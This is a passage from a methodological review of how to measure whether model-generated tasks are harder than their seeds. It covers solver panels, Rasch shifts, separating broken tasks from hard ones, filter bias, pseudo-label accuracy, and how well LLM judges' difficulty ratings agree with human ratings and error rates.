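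Changes in difficulty are hard to measure on any scale when a solver fails or solves nearly everything. A solver at 3% has almost no room to fall, and one at 99% may score the same even when the tasks are harder. Guessing also raises the lowest score a solver is likely to get. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a 2026 study of benchmark data, includes a version of the item response model with a guessing parameter, the chance that a minimally capable model answers correctly. If that chance is 25%, as on a four-option question, a fall from 30% to 27% is a shift of nearly 1 logit, but few studies could distinguish it from noise. A pilot run on the seed tasks can identify solvers that start between about 20% and 80%.

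### SSLogic: showing that difficulty stayed the same

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, used outside solvers to support the opposite claim, that their new tasks were no harder. They wanted to attribute later training gains to better tasks rather than to a change in difficulty. Their system, SSLogic, has agents write programs that generate logic puzzles and check the answers. It expanded 400 puzzle families to 953.

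Each program accepts a difficulty level, which controls features such as the size of a graph or the depth of recursion. The comparison sampled equally from levels 5, 7 and 10.

| Model that evolved the tasks | Solver | Seed tasks | Evolved tasks | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 59.1% | 65.7% | −3 to +16 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Doubao | 63.1% | 65.7% | −6 to +11 |
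| o4-mini | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 61.7% | 61.0% | −12 to +10 |
| o4-mini | Doubao | 60.5% | 58.8% | −13 to +9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that difficulty did not drift systematically. The intervals all include zero, but they are so wide that the evolved tasks could be 13 points harder for one solver or 16 points easier for another. A claim of equal difficulty needs narrower intervals. To put a 95% interval within 5 points of zero, a study with one attempt per task would need roughly 750 tasks per set, even if the observed difference were zero.

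The results by level are no more precise. At level 7, both solvers did about 9 points better on the evolved tasks, while at level 10 one did the same on both sets and the other did 2 points worse on the evolved tasks. The published rates are all multiples of 1/55 or 1/53, which suggests about 55 tasks at each level and a standard error of about 9 points for the difference between sets. Solve rates fell from level 7 to level 10 for both solvers on both sets, so higher levels do seem to make tasks harder. But a level is a setting inside one program, so level 7 in a new family may differ in difficulty from level 7 in the family it came from.

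The evolved programs were more complicated. The average number of decision points in the code rose from 28 for the seeds to 80 for the tasks that DeepSeek evolved. In one example, a puzzle about bacteria spreading between four neighboring cells on a 3×3 grid became one with eight neighbors on a 6×6 grid. A reader would probably rate the new puzzle as harder, but there was no detectable overall fall in the panel's solve rates. Broken tasks don't explain this, because defects normally lower solve rates.

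Liu and colleagues also compared training on 236 seed tasks with training on 236 evolved tasks, all at level 7. Averaged over three checkpoints, scores were 0.8 points higher on logic tests and 1.2 points higher on math with the evolved tasks. If these small gains are real, the evolved tasks trained models better without being measurably harder.

### Code2Math: a larger fall that differs between solvers

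*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to try to make math problems harder. The first rewrites a problem, using Python to search for new patterns and test ideas. The second checks the solution, and the third accepts the problem only if it rates the key insight as harder to find. The team ran the system on 100 seed problems, using five different models for the rewriting. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, then certified between 74 and 98 new problems per model.

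Six solvers attempted the seeds and the certified problems. The solve rate fell in 28 of the 30 combinations of solver and rewriting model, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The largest falls came when Gemini 3 Pro was the rewriter. The last column below gives these falls as Rasch shifts.

| Solver | Seeds | Evolved by Gemini | Fall (points) | Shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16% | 7% | 9 | 0.9 |
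| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 18% | 2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 48% | 8% | 40 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 24% | 32 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 70% | 52% | 18 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 70% | 61% | 9 | 0.4 |

The average fall is 18 points, which is good evidence that these problems are harder for this panel to solve under the test's limits. But the rewriting probably didn't add a fixed amount of difficulty, because that would have produced about equal shifts across the solvers. The shifts for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Qwen3-235B differ by about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

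Time limits may explain part of the fall. Guo and colleagues stopped solvers at a token limit or after 30 minutes, and more attempts ran out of time on the evolved problems. A model that writes long solutions, or whose provider was slow that day, would have more attempts cut off than others. Rerunning the unfinished attempts with higher limits would show how much of the fall this explains.

The comparison also has weaknesses that pairing would reduce. The seed rates cover all 100 problems, but the evolved rates leave out up to 26 seeds for which the system produced no certified problem. Guo and colleagues do report a matched figure, in which solvers failed the evolved version in 166 of the 338 cases where they had solved the seed. This overstates the effect because some of the original successes were lucky. A solver with an independent 60% chance of solving each problem would, on average,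 fail 40% of the evolved versions of seeds it had solved, even if they were no harder. The figure should be reported with the reverse count, which is the number of cases where a solver failed the seed but solved the evolved version.

GPT-5.2 (high) marked the answers, certified the problems and served as one of the solvers, so its result as a solver is not fully independent. Human marking matched its verdicts on 92.5% of 1,226 responses.

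In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on either 2,500 original problems or those problems plus evolved versions. Adding the evolved problems raised the average score on three years of the AIME, an American math competition, from 39.9% to 44.4% for the smaller model and from 55.6% to 60.2% for the larger. But the second training set was bigger, so some or all of the gain could come from more problems and more training steps. A fairer comparison would add an equal number of ordinary problems to the original set.

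### Absolute Zero: a trained and an untrained solver

Chae and colleagues tested whether Absolute Zero's generator produced harder tasks as training went on. They collected 800 questions from different points in training, each asking for the output of a given program. Two solvers answered every question eight times: the 7-billion-parameter model that Absolute Zero had trained, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model that training started from.

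This design corrects the main fault of the training log, because neither solver changes from one group of questions to the next. Solve rates fell and responses grew longer on later questions, so Chae and colleagues conclude that the generator wrote harder questions over time. The untrained solver gives cleaner evidence because the other solver was trained on questions from the same generator.

Their graph of the result has no standard errors. If the 800 questions were divided evenly among ten points in training, each would have 80. With solve rates spread as in Miller's example, the standard error of a difference between two points would be about 5 percentage points, so the test would reliably detect a fall of about 14 percentage points but not one of 5. Both solvers also share an origin with the generator, so the test can't distinguish questions that are hard in general from questions that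 exploit a weakness of this one model. Adding two or three solvers from other model families would have taken little extra work.

### What longer solutions add

Token counts can show extra work that solve rates don't, which is useful when a solver gets nearly every task right. If a strong solver gets 98% of both the old and new tasks right but needs 3,500 tokens for the new ones instead of 2,000, the new tasks probably require more steps.

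But length also depends on how the solver works through a task, which training changes. During Liu and colleagues' training runs, average responses grew from about 2,150 to 3,300 tokens on the evolved tasks and shrank from about 2,400 to 1,200 on the seeds, although tests with the outside solvers had shown no clear difference in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth in length under Absolute Zero depended on the type of task. It was largest when the model had to find an input that produces a given output, because it did this by trial and error. A change in the mix of task types could therefore raise the average token count by itself.

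In Chae and colleagues' results, the measured increase in difficulty also depends on the solver. Both of their solvers wrote longer responses to later questions, but the trained solver's responses lengthened more. An analyst who had only the trained solver's token counts would have inferred a larger increase in difficulty than one who had only the untrained solver's.

A long response can also come from tedious arithmetic rather than a demanding idea. Guo and colleagues read the longest responses to evolved problems as signs of deeper search and self-correction, but a problem with twice as many routine steps would produce long responses too. Token counts are safest to compare when the solver is frozen and the tasks are of one type. Analysts should also report how many attempts hit the token limit, because those attempts make the average too low. Dropping the failed attempts doesn't fix this,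 because it removes the tasks that were hardest for the solver.

### Difficulty for one model family

The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every solver. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found clear exceptions in the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 reasoning questions. Two models based on Llama 3 70B differed by only seven correct answers in total, yet one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. In another pair, one model scored about 30 points higher than the other on questions where the correct option was A, but about 35 points lower where it was C. A generator that changed only how often A is correct could make tasks look harder for one of these models and easier for the other. Balancing the position of the correct answer in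 multiple-choice tasks removes this effect.

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that a question can look easy because it fits one model's biases, and they reward the generator for questions on which three frozen solvers give different answers. Over eight batches, the disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the three solvers were the same Qwen model at different temperatures, and the third was a small Llama model. The increase could therefore mean that the questions became harder for all three solvers, or that the generator found questions that Llama in particular gets wrong. Reporting how often each solver matches trusted answers would distinguish these possibilities.

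The Code2Math panel has a similar limitation. Two of its six solvers are GPT-5.2 at different settings and two are DeepSeek models, so it covers only four families. A simple check is to remove each solver in turn. Without DeepSeek-Reasoner, the average fall on the Gemini-evolved problems is 14 points instead of 18, so that model alone does not account for the fall. A stricter check treats the six solvers as a sample from all the solvers the claim is meant to cover. The 95% interval for the average fall then runs from about 3 to 34 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for some of the solvers being related. Testing more problems would not narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from how differently the solvers responded.

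Generators may also write tasks that suit solvers from their own model family. Liu and colleagues suspected this when DeepSeek-Reasoner did 6.6 points better on tasks evolved by DeepSeek-Chat than on the seeds. They estimated the inflation at 6.6 points, but the interval for the difference includes zero. On a smaller set of 170 questions matched by seed, the same solver did 4.2 points better on tasks evolved by DeepSeek and 3.9 points better on those evolved by o4-mini, which gives little sign of a family advantage. In *Code2Math*, DeepSeek-Chat's solve rate rose from 16% to 19% on problems it had evolved and fell on those evolved by other models, but the rise is only about half a standard error. Neither study is large enough to establish whether generators favor their own family, so a panel should include solvers from outside the generator's family and report results for any solvers from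 within it separately.

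## Telling hard tasks from broken ones

Broken tasks lower a panel's solve rate just as harder tasks do. A task with no solution or a wrong reference answer looks like the hardest one in a table of solve rates, because every competent solver fails it.

### Separating validity from difficulty

Call a task valid if its wording is clear, it has a solution, and the marking accepts correct answers. The solve rate for a set of tasks is then

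observed solve rate = v × s + (1 − v) × b

where v is the share of valid tasks, s is the solve rate on valid tasks, and b is how often solvers match the reference answer on broken ones. The last term is usually small, but it grows when solvers make the same mistake as the model that wrote the reference answer.

Suppose b is zero and solvers succeed on 60% of valid tasks in both the old and new sets. If the share of valid tasks falls from 95% to 75%, the observed solve rate falls from 0.95 × 60% = 57% to 0.75 × 60% = 45%. With 400 tasks per set and one attempt at each, this 12-point fall is more than three standard errors from zero, even though the valid tasks are no harder. With more tasks, we could be more certain that the solve rate fell, but we still wouldn't know why.

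Comparing solvers gives a partial clue. If b is zero, extra broken tasks lower every solver's rate by the same proportion, about a fifth in this example. A solver that gets 90% of valid tasks right loses 18 points, and one that gets 20% right loses 4. On the logit scale these are shifts of about 1.0 and 0.3, but a uniform rise in difficulty would shift both equally. In *Code2Math*, Qwen3-235B's solve rate fell by a tenth from the seed problems to those evolved by Gemini, while DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell by more than four fifths, so broken tasks alone can't explain those results. The clue is only partial because real difficulty seldom affects all solvers equally either.

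Difficulty and defects also tend to rise together. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write problems on topics that it often got wrong. The model's solve rate was 45% on one set of 20 problems about modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% on the established MATH benchmark. But it also wrote more flawed problems on the topics where it was weakest. Fu and colleagues removed flawed problems and took answers from three stronger models, checking that the answers agreed and then checking them by hand. Without those steps, the flaws would have made the problems look harder than they were.

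### Running the task

The easiest checks are those a program can run. For a coding task, a program can run the reference solution against the tests. For a math task, it may be able to substitute the answer into the stated conditions or search small cases exhaustively. These checks catch a solution that contradicts its tests, but not a problem statement that omits something the tests require.

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such omissions can matter. The team had GPT-4o write Python problems based on MBPP, a set of basic coding exercises, along with solutions and tests. A program ran each solution and returned any errors to the model for repair, and the team excluded problems that still failed. Some of the remaining problem statements were still unclear. For example, a problem might not specify whether to return None or −1 for an empty array, so even a skilled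 solver would have to guess.

The team then had a model add the missing details to both the seeds and the new problems. The table shows solve rates before and after this step. The gap is the seed rate minus the rate on new problems, in percentage points.

| Solver | Seeds, before → after | New problems, before → after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66.6% → 70.1% | 58.3% → 70.1% | 8.3 | −0.1 |
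| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.0% → 66.0% | 57.0% → 67.3% | 1.1 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.4% → 70.9% | 55.3% → 64.7% | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% → 60.4% | 34.3% → 45.8% | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 46.8% → 52.4% | 31.4% → 38.8% | 15.4 | 13.6 |

For o4-mini, the new problems looked 8.3 points harder than the seeds, or about two and a half standard errors. Clarifying the statements removed this gap. For Claude and the two Qwen models, most of the gap remained, so the new problems probably are harder for them. For another set, GPT-4o was instructed to make every modified problem harder. Those problems also stayed harder after clarification, by about 14 points for Claude and 7 for o4-mini.

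Some of the gain may come from hints rather than from removing ambiguity. An added detail can make a problem easier by pointing out a case that the solver should have found itself. Garg and colleagues checked 100 rewritten problems per dataset by hand and found that none had changed the core question, but that check doesn't rule out such hints.

### Re-solving with a stronger model

A reference solution and its tests can share a mistake, so the next check is to have a stronger model solve the task several times without seeing the reference answer. If most attempts match the reference, the task is probably sound. If most agree on a different answer, the reference is suspect. If the attempts disagree with each other, the task may be very hard or unclear, and a person needs to look at it.

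Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, used a simpler version of this check on competitive programming tasks written by models. They determined the expected test outputs by majority vote among candidate solutions, then had GPT-5 attempt the tasks at high reasoning effort. They dropped the roughly 36.9% of tasks on which GPT-5 passed none of the tests. They reasoned that a task is probably ambiguous or underspecified if such a capable model fails it completely.

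In a human audit of 150 randomly sampled training tasks, 90.0% were well defined (95% interval about 84% to 94%). The reference solutions were correct for 87.3% of the tasks, so at least one task in eight had an error. The voted test outputs were also 87.3% accurate.

The assumption that the rejected tasks were broken is plausible, but a complete failure could also mean that the task was very hard or that the voted outputs were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the rejected tasks were sound. They would make up 0.369 × 0.40, or about 15%, of all the tasks generated. If 90% of the remaining tasks were sound, they would add another 57%. The filter would then have discarded about a fifth of all the sound tasks, and probably the hardest fifth. Auditing a random sample of rejected tasks would provide an estimate of the real figure to use in place of the 40%.

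### Agreement among unrelated solvers

Even a strong model tends to repeat its mistakes when it attempts a task again. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 real programming tasks with known outputs. A vote among four solutions from DeepSeek's R1 gave the correct output 89.9% of the time, and replacing two of those solutions with two from Qwen3-235B raised the figure to 92.6%. In another test on the same collection of tasks, increasing the number of R1 solutions from four to sixteen raised accuracy only from 94.4% to 95.1%. Adding a different model seems to help more than adding attempts.

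The most useful sign of a broken task is that unrelated solvers independently give the same answer and it differs from the reference. Agreement with the reference is weaker evidence that a task is sound, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistake. If the solvers give different answers from one another, that is only weak evidence of a defect, since this also happens on sound tasks that are hard.

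### A blind audit by experts

Only people who know the subject can settle many of these cases. They can't check every task, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many are broken:

1. Draw equal random samples of old and new tasks, after all filtering, and mix them.
2. Hide each task's origin, its reference answer and the solvers' results.
3. Have two experts solve each task separately and write down any other reasonable reading of it.
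4. Show them the reference answer and ask them to classify the task as sound, ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly marked. A third expert settles disagreements.
5. Report the share of sound tasks in each set, and compare the panel's solve rates on those tasks alone.

Step 2 hides the results because an expert who knows that every solver failed a task will look harder for faults. Step 3 includes a check for other readings of the statement because an answer other than the reference may also fit it. An auditor who checked only whether the reference answer fits would pass such a task.

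A clean audit doesn't show that there are no broken tasks. If a share p of all tasks is broken, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of n tasks finds none broken, the upper limit on the share of broken tasks is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 tasks and 1% for 300. If solvers succeed on 60% of valid tasks, a 3% share of broken tasks would lower the observed solve rate by at most 1.8 points. A clean audit of 100 new tasks would therefore rule out defects as the main cause of a 12-point fall.

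This calculation assumes the experts notice every fault. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to about 3.7%. Adding some tasks with known faults to the sample would show how many the experts miss.

Detecting a fall in validity from 95% to 75% between two sets requires about 46 tasks per set, by the sample-size formula in the previous section, but detecting a fall from 95% to 90% requires about 430. An audit of 100 tasks per set can easily miss the smaller fall, which would lower the solve rate by 3 points in the example above.

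### Why label accuracy fell in VisPlay and rose in EasyRL

Pseudo-labels make broken tasks more likely, because the model that supplies the reference answers is often the solver being trained. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model on questions that it writes about images, using the majority answer among the solver's attempts as the reference. Before a penalty for repetition, the generator's reward is 1 − |2c − 1|, where c is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, so the reward is highest when c is one half. A hard question can split the solver's answers this way, but an ambiguous question would earn the same reward if the solver read it one way in half its attempts and another way in the other half.

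He and colleagues generated questions about the same 200 images in each of three rounds and used another model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate what share of the pseudo-labels were correct. The estimate fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%, which they attribute to increasing difficulty. But the unchanged base model's accuracy fell only from 39.0% to 37.5% and then 36.0%. If each round had 200 questions, that 3-point fall is smaller than its standard error of nearly 5 points, while the 11-point fall in label accuracy is more than twice its standard error. There is therefore stronger evidence that the labels got worse than that the questions got harder. Label accuracy also fell in R-Zero, which a later section examines.

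*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend with a system called EasyRL. Over three rounds, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 31.9% to 38.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 41.1% to 46.5% for one with 7 billion. The main difference is that EasyRL labels a fixed pool of 18,000 existing math problems instead of generating new ones, so the share of broken problems stays the same while the model that labels them improves. EasyRL also trains the model first on 2,000 easier problems with correct answers and leaves the problems the model is least certain about for later rounds.

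But label accuracy fell on the problems that EasyRL selected from those it had put off. For the smaller model, it was 24.7% in the second round and 13.8% in the third. These were the problems that were hardest for the model to label. They came from the same fixed pool, so the fall can't be due to a generator writing worse ones.

This gives some support to He and colleagues' explanation, because it shows that label accuracy can fall steeply without any new defects in the questions. Experts could audit VisPlay's first-round and third-round questions to check whether the questions also became worse. Either way, solve rate is a poor measure of difficulty when about 39% of the labels are wrong.

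### Filters that reject hard tasks

Automatic filters can also reject sound tasks because they are hard. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for generating math problems, tested a filter that asks a 7-billion-parameter math model whether a problem is solvable. The test used 500 human-written problems from the MATH benchmark, rated 1 to 5 for difficulty.

| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected as unsolvable | Share rejected |
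|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 | 134 | 66 | 49% |
| All | 500 | 151 | 30% |

These are established problems with known answers, so nearly all the rejections must be mistakes. The filter didn't help training either. Seegmiller and colleagues started with 150,000 generated problems, and the filter kept about 70,000. A model trained on the filtered set averaged 71.2 on two math tests, compared with 73.0 for one trained on the full set. When they cut both sets to 45,000 problems, the averages were 69.4 and 69.6, so the problems the filter kept were no better for training than the unfiltered ones.

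Such a filter can hide a real rise in difficulty. Suppose all the tasks are sound, and solvers succeed on 90% of ordinary tasks and 40% of hard ones. If hard tasks make up 20% of the old set and 60% of the new one, the solve rate falls from 80% to 60%. Now suppose developers filter only the new set, and the filter keeps 80% of ordinary tasks but only half of the hard ones. The solve rate on the new set becomes 66%, so the measured fall is 14 points instead of 20. Filtering both sets gives a fall of about 17 points, which is still too small.

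Checks that run code are also biased. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering favors problems that need only short chains of reasoning. A problem passes only if the generator produces a working solution, so the filter tends to remove sound problems that the generator can't solve.

Developers can test a filter on hard problems known to be sound, as Seegmiller and colleagues did, and report how many it rejects at each level. For measuring difficulty, flagging tasks with the filter is safer than deleting them. Experts can then audit random samples of the flagged and unflagged tasks in each set. Weighting the results by the size of each group estimates validity for the whole set. The solve rate on the sound tasks, weighted the same way, still includes the hard ones that the filter would have removed.

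## Comparing judges' difficulty ratings with human ratings and human error rates

An expert audit can remove broken tasks, but it does not show how hard the remaining tasks are. In a paper, "human evaluation" may mean that experts rated how hard the tasks look, that people attempted the tasks and their error rate was recorded, or that experts checked whether the tasks are well made. These measurements support different claims, and a judge's ratings can agree with one but not another.

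### What each kind of human evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' opinions of difficulty | The tasks look harder to people who know the subject | How often anyone fails them |
| People's error rates or solution times | The tasks are harder for that group under those conditions | Whether other people, or models, also find them harder |
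| Experts' ratings of quality | The tasks are sound and suit their purpose | Whether they are hard, or useful for training |

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reading questions at eight levels of difficulty. Three experts compared pairs of questions from adjacent levels. Their consensus matched the intended order for 76% of the system's pairs, compared with 43% when the same model received all the requirements in a single prompt. This is good evidence that experts can see the difference between levels. But no students answered the questions, so the study doesn't show whether the higher levels produce more mistakes. A judge also compared the questions, and its scores correlated at only 0.34 with the experts' scores.

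Human error rates are closer than ratings to what most people mean by difficulty, but they depend on who takes the test, how much time they have and whether they can guess. When nearly everyone answers correctly, solution times may still distinguish harder tasks from easier ones, although longer tasks also take longer to read.

Quality ratings depend heavily on the criteria. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to generate Vietnamese grade 12 math questions and the same model, with a different prompt, to verify them. With each of two models, it produced a verified draft for 94% of the 50 questions requested. Teachers who didn't know which model had written a question judged about 95% of the drafts they reviewed mathematically correct, but passed only about 56%. To pass, a question also had to match the curriculum and score at least 4 out of 5 for clarity and for fitting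 its intended level. Papers should report these criteria separately, because correctness matters more for a training set than the overall pass rate, which matters most to a school that wants to use the questions in an exam.

### Difficulty labels and student errors in a data-science course

*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) compared models' difficulty labels with real students' mistakes. An and Wang had two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, write 378 multiple-choice questions for two courses at Drexel University. Each set of six had two questions that the model labeled Easy, two Medium and two Hard. Students, who didn't see the labels, gave 7,888 responses to 311 of the questions in short quizzes during lectures.

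The rank correlation between the difficulty label and the share of students who answered wrongly was 0.06. The models had also assigned each question a level in Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies questions by the kind of thinking they require, from recall upwards. This level correlated at 0.90 with the difficulty label but only 0.02 with student error. Questions labeled harder also had longer wording and longer answer options, yet students did slightly better on questions with longer options.

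The quizzes were easy enough that about 70% of the questions were answered correctly by every student, so those questions tie for easiest. These ties explain only part of the weak correlation. If the labels were evenly divided and the models had labeled every question that anyone missed as Hard, the correlation could still have reached about 0.8. With 311 questions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.17, which rules out a moderate relationship on these quizzes, but harder quizzes might reveal one.

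These labels also differ somewhat from a judge's ratings. Each model had to produce equal numbers of Easy, Medium and Hard questions, so the study tests whether a generator can write questions at a requested difficulty. It is therefore directly relevant to an automated curriculum whose developers ask for harder tasks and then report the requested level as the difficulty.

### Twelve judges on two medical exams

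Judges do better when they rate existing exam questions. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used questions from the USMLE, the US licensing exam for doctors, and the PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants. Real candidates' results determined each question's difficulty. Twelve models estimated the difficulty percentile, from 0 to 100, of each of 201 USMLE and 158 PANCE questions. Seven of them, all with public weights, also chose the harder question in each of 1,200 pairs per exam. They judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

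The table shows seven of the 12 judges. A dash means that the model did not compare pairs.

| Judge | Rank correlation, USMLE | Rank correlation, PANCE | Pairs correct, USMLE | Pairs correct, PANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 58.4% | 60.4% |
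| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 56.2% | 57.2% |

The best judges recover some information about difficulty. Their correlations exceed the 0.25 that the winning system achieved in a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of USMLE questions. But even the best judge is too unreliable to decide which of two particular tasks is harder. Its correlation of 0.49, the highest in the study, corresponds to ordering about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs correctly, compared with half by guessing.

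Having judges compare two questions directly did not help much. Gemma 4 did about as well as its separate ratings would imply, and Llama 3.3 did worse on PANCE pairs than its ratings would suggest. Depending on the model and exam, judges changed their choice in 15 to 37% of pairs when the order of the questions was reversed. Even on pairs where a judge chose consistently, no model was right more than about 66% of the time.

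The judges also placed questions too low on the scale. An average question belongs near the 50th percentile, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating was 19 for the USMLE and 12 for the PANCE. All 12 judges averaged below 50 on the PANCE, and ten of them did on the USMLE. This error doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it would matter to anyone who used the ratings as absolute levels.

Xiong and colleagues then tried to teach the judges what makes these questions hard. They gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred other questions from each exam with their true difficulty, had it write a guide, and asked all the judges to rate the test questions again using the guide. The judges used more of the scale, but the rank correlation fell on both exams for all five commercial models, though only very slightly for Opus 5.

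### QuantumBench: a judge and three experts

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's difficulty ratings with experts' ratings instead of human error rates. The benchmark has 769 multiple-choice questions from university courses in quantum science. Three researchers rated the questions' difficulty from 1 to 5, skipping topics outside their expertise, and the median rating became each question's difficulty label. GPT-5-chat-latest then rated the same questions using the same written criteria.

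The experts put most questions at level 2 or 3. The judge spread its ratings roughly evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, so it rated the questions as harder overall. Minami and colleagues suggest that the judge could not distinguish the middle levels, or that long descriptions and many equations made simple problems look difficult. Judges in the medical study made the opposite error and underestimated difficulty, so a developer can't correct judges' ratings by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

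This comparison shows that the judge and the experts disagreed, but not which of them rated difficulty more accurately. The experts were three of the benchmark's authors, and nobody measured how often people get the questions wrong. The experts' labels predicted models' performance only loosely. Models' accuracy fell as the level rose, but the difference between levels 2 and 3 was not statistically significant. Minami and colleagues could have compared the judge's labels with the same accuracy figures, which would have shown whether the judge or the experts better predicted where models fail.

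The models averaged only 29.2% accuracy on one question that the experts rated easy. It asks whether two angular momentum operators form a complete set, meaning that their values together identify a single quantum state. The example answer that Minami and colleagues print contains a reasoning error. The question's wording may also have lowered accuracy, because the two values fix a particle's angular state but not its distance from the origin, so the correct answer depends on which states the question covers. A gap between experts' ratings and solve rates is therefore a good reason to audit a task before calling it hard for models.

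### When a judge treats real and generated problems differently

A judge that is unreliable on single tasks could still be useful for comparing large sets. Suppose new tasks are harder than old ones by half a standard deviation, and the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with true difficulty. The average rating should rise by about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error is √(2/400), or about 0.07, so the judge would probably detect the difference. But this works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both sets. If it rates generated tasks higher for some reason other than difficulty, adding more tasks will shrink the standard error without removing the bias.

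In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label 1,825 problems from the programming site LeetCode as Easy, Medium or Hard. Its labels matched the site's for 37.75% of the problems. Tabib and Deedar also had GPT-4o write 385 new Hard problems, based on 21 real ones, and then label the new problems.

| GPT-4o's label | Real Hard problems | Problems GPT-4o wrote as Hard |
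|---|---|---|
| Easy | 321 (83.4%) | 0 |
| Medium | 43 (11.2%) | 384 (99.7%) |
| Hard | 21 (5.5%) | 1 (0.3%) |

Tabib and Deedar emphasize that GPT-4o labeled nearly all of its own Hard problems only Medium, but the comparison between the columns matters more for evaluating a curriculum. If Easy counts as 1, Medium as 2 and Hard as 3, the real problems average 1.22 and the generated ones 2.00. If one problem were drawn at random from each column, the generated problem would have the higher label 83% of the time and the lower label 5% of the time. A developer who used GPT-4o to compare these two sets would report that the generated problems were much harder than the ones people wrote.

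The generated problems might really be harder, but no solver attempted them, so the study can't settle this. The judge also may not have seen comparable text. Tabib and Deedar removed or paraphrased the numerical constraints in the real problems, such as the maximum input size. These numbers often determine the difficulty, since a simple method that works for 100 items may be far too slow for 100,000. They had asked GPT-4o to include large inputs and tight constraints in its own problems, and they report removing only comments about difficulty from those. If the numbers stayed in, the generated problems kept clues to difficulty that the real ones had lost. GPT-4o may also respond differently to its own writing, which would be a form of self-preference if it favored its own style.

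Two other features limit how far the result generalizes. The 385 generated problems come from only 21 originals, so they are far from independent. The study also contrasts GPT-4o with a conventional machine-learning model that reached 86% accuracy, but that model received the site's acceptance rates, which record how often people's submitted solutions succeed. The contrast therefore shows the value of acceptance rates more than any weakness in how GPT-4o reads a problem. Showing the judge both sets of problems with their constraints intact, and running a few solvers on them, would resolve most of these doubts.

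### Where human and model difficulty agree and part

All these comparisons treat people as the standard, but a task can be hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, measured how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for models. They collected math questions from the Korean college entrance exam, with student error rates for 339 of them. The rates come from an educational broadcaster that gathers answers from a large share of the students after each exam.

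Students' error rates had a correlation of −0.52 with the models' average accuracy on each question when the models had to answer without reasoning first, accounting for 27% of the variation between questions. The examiners' point values, a rough expert rating of difficulty, accounted for 15%. When the models could reason at length, these figures fell to 18% and 5%. The comparison somewhat favors the error rates because these questions are worth either 3 or 4 points, and a two-level rating can't capture much detail. Still, the results are evidence that measured errors contain information that the examiners' ratings don't.

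How closely a model's errors follow human errors depends on how capable the model is. The table shows results with reasoning switched on. The slope is the number of percentage points the model's error rate rises for each percentage-point rise in the human error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 18% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 0.32 |
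| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 0.01 |

The two small models did much worse on questions that more students missed. Gemini 3 Pro solved almost every question, so the student error rate barely predicts where it fails.

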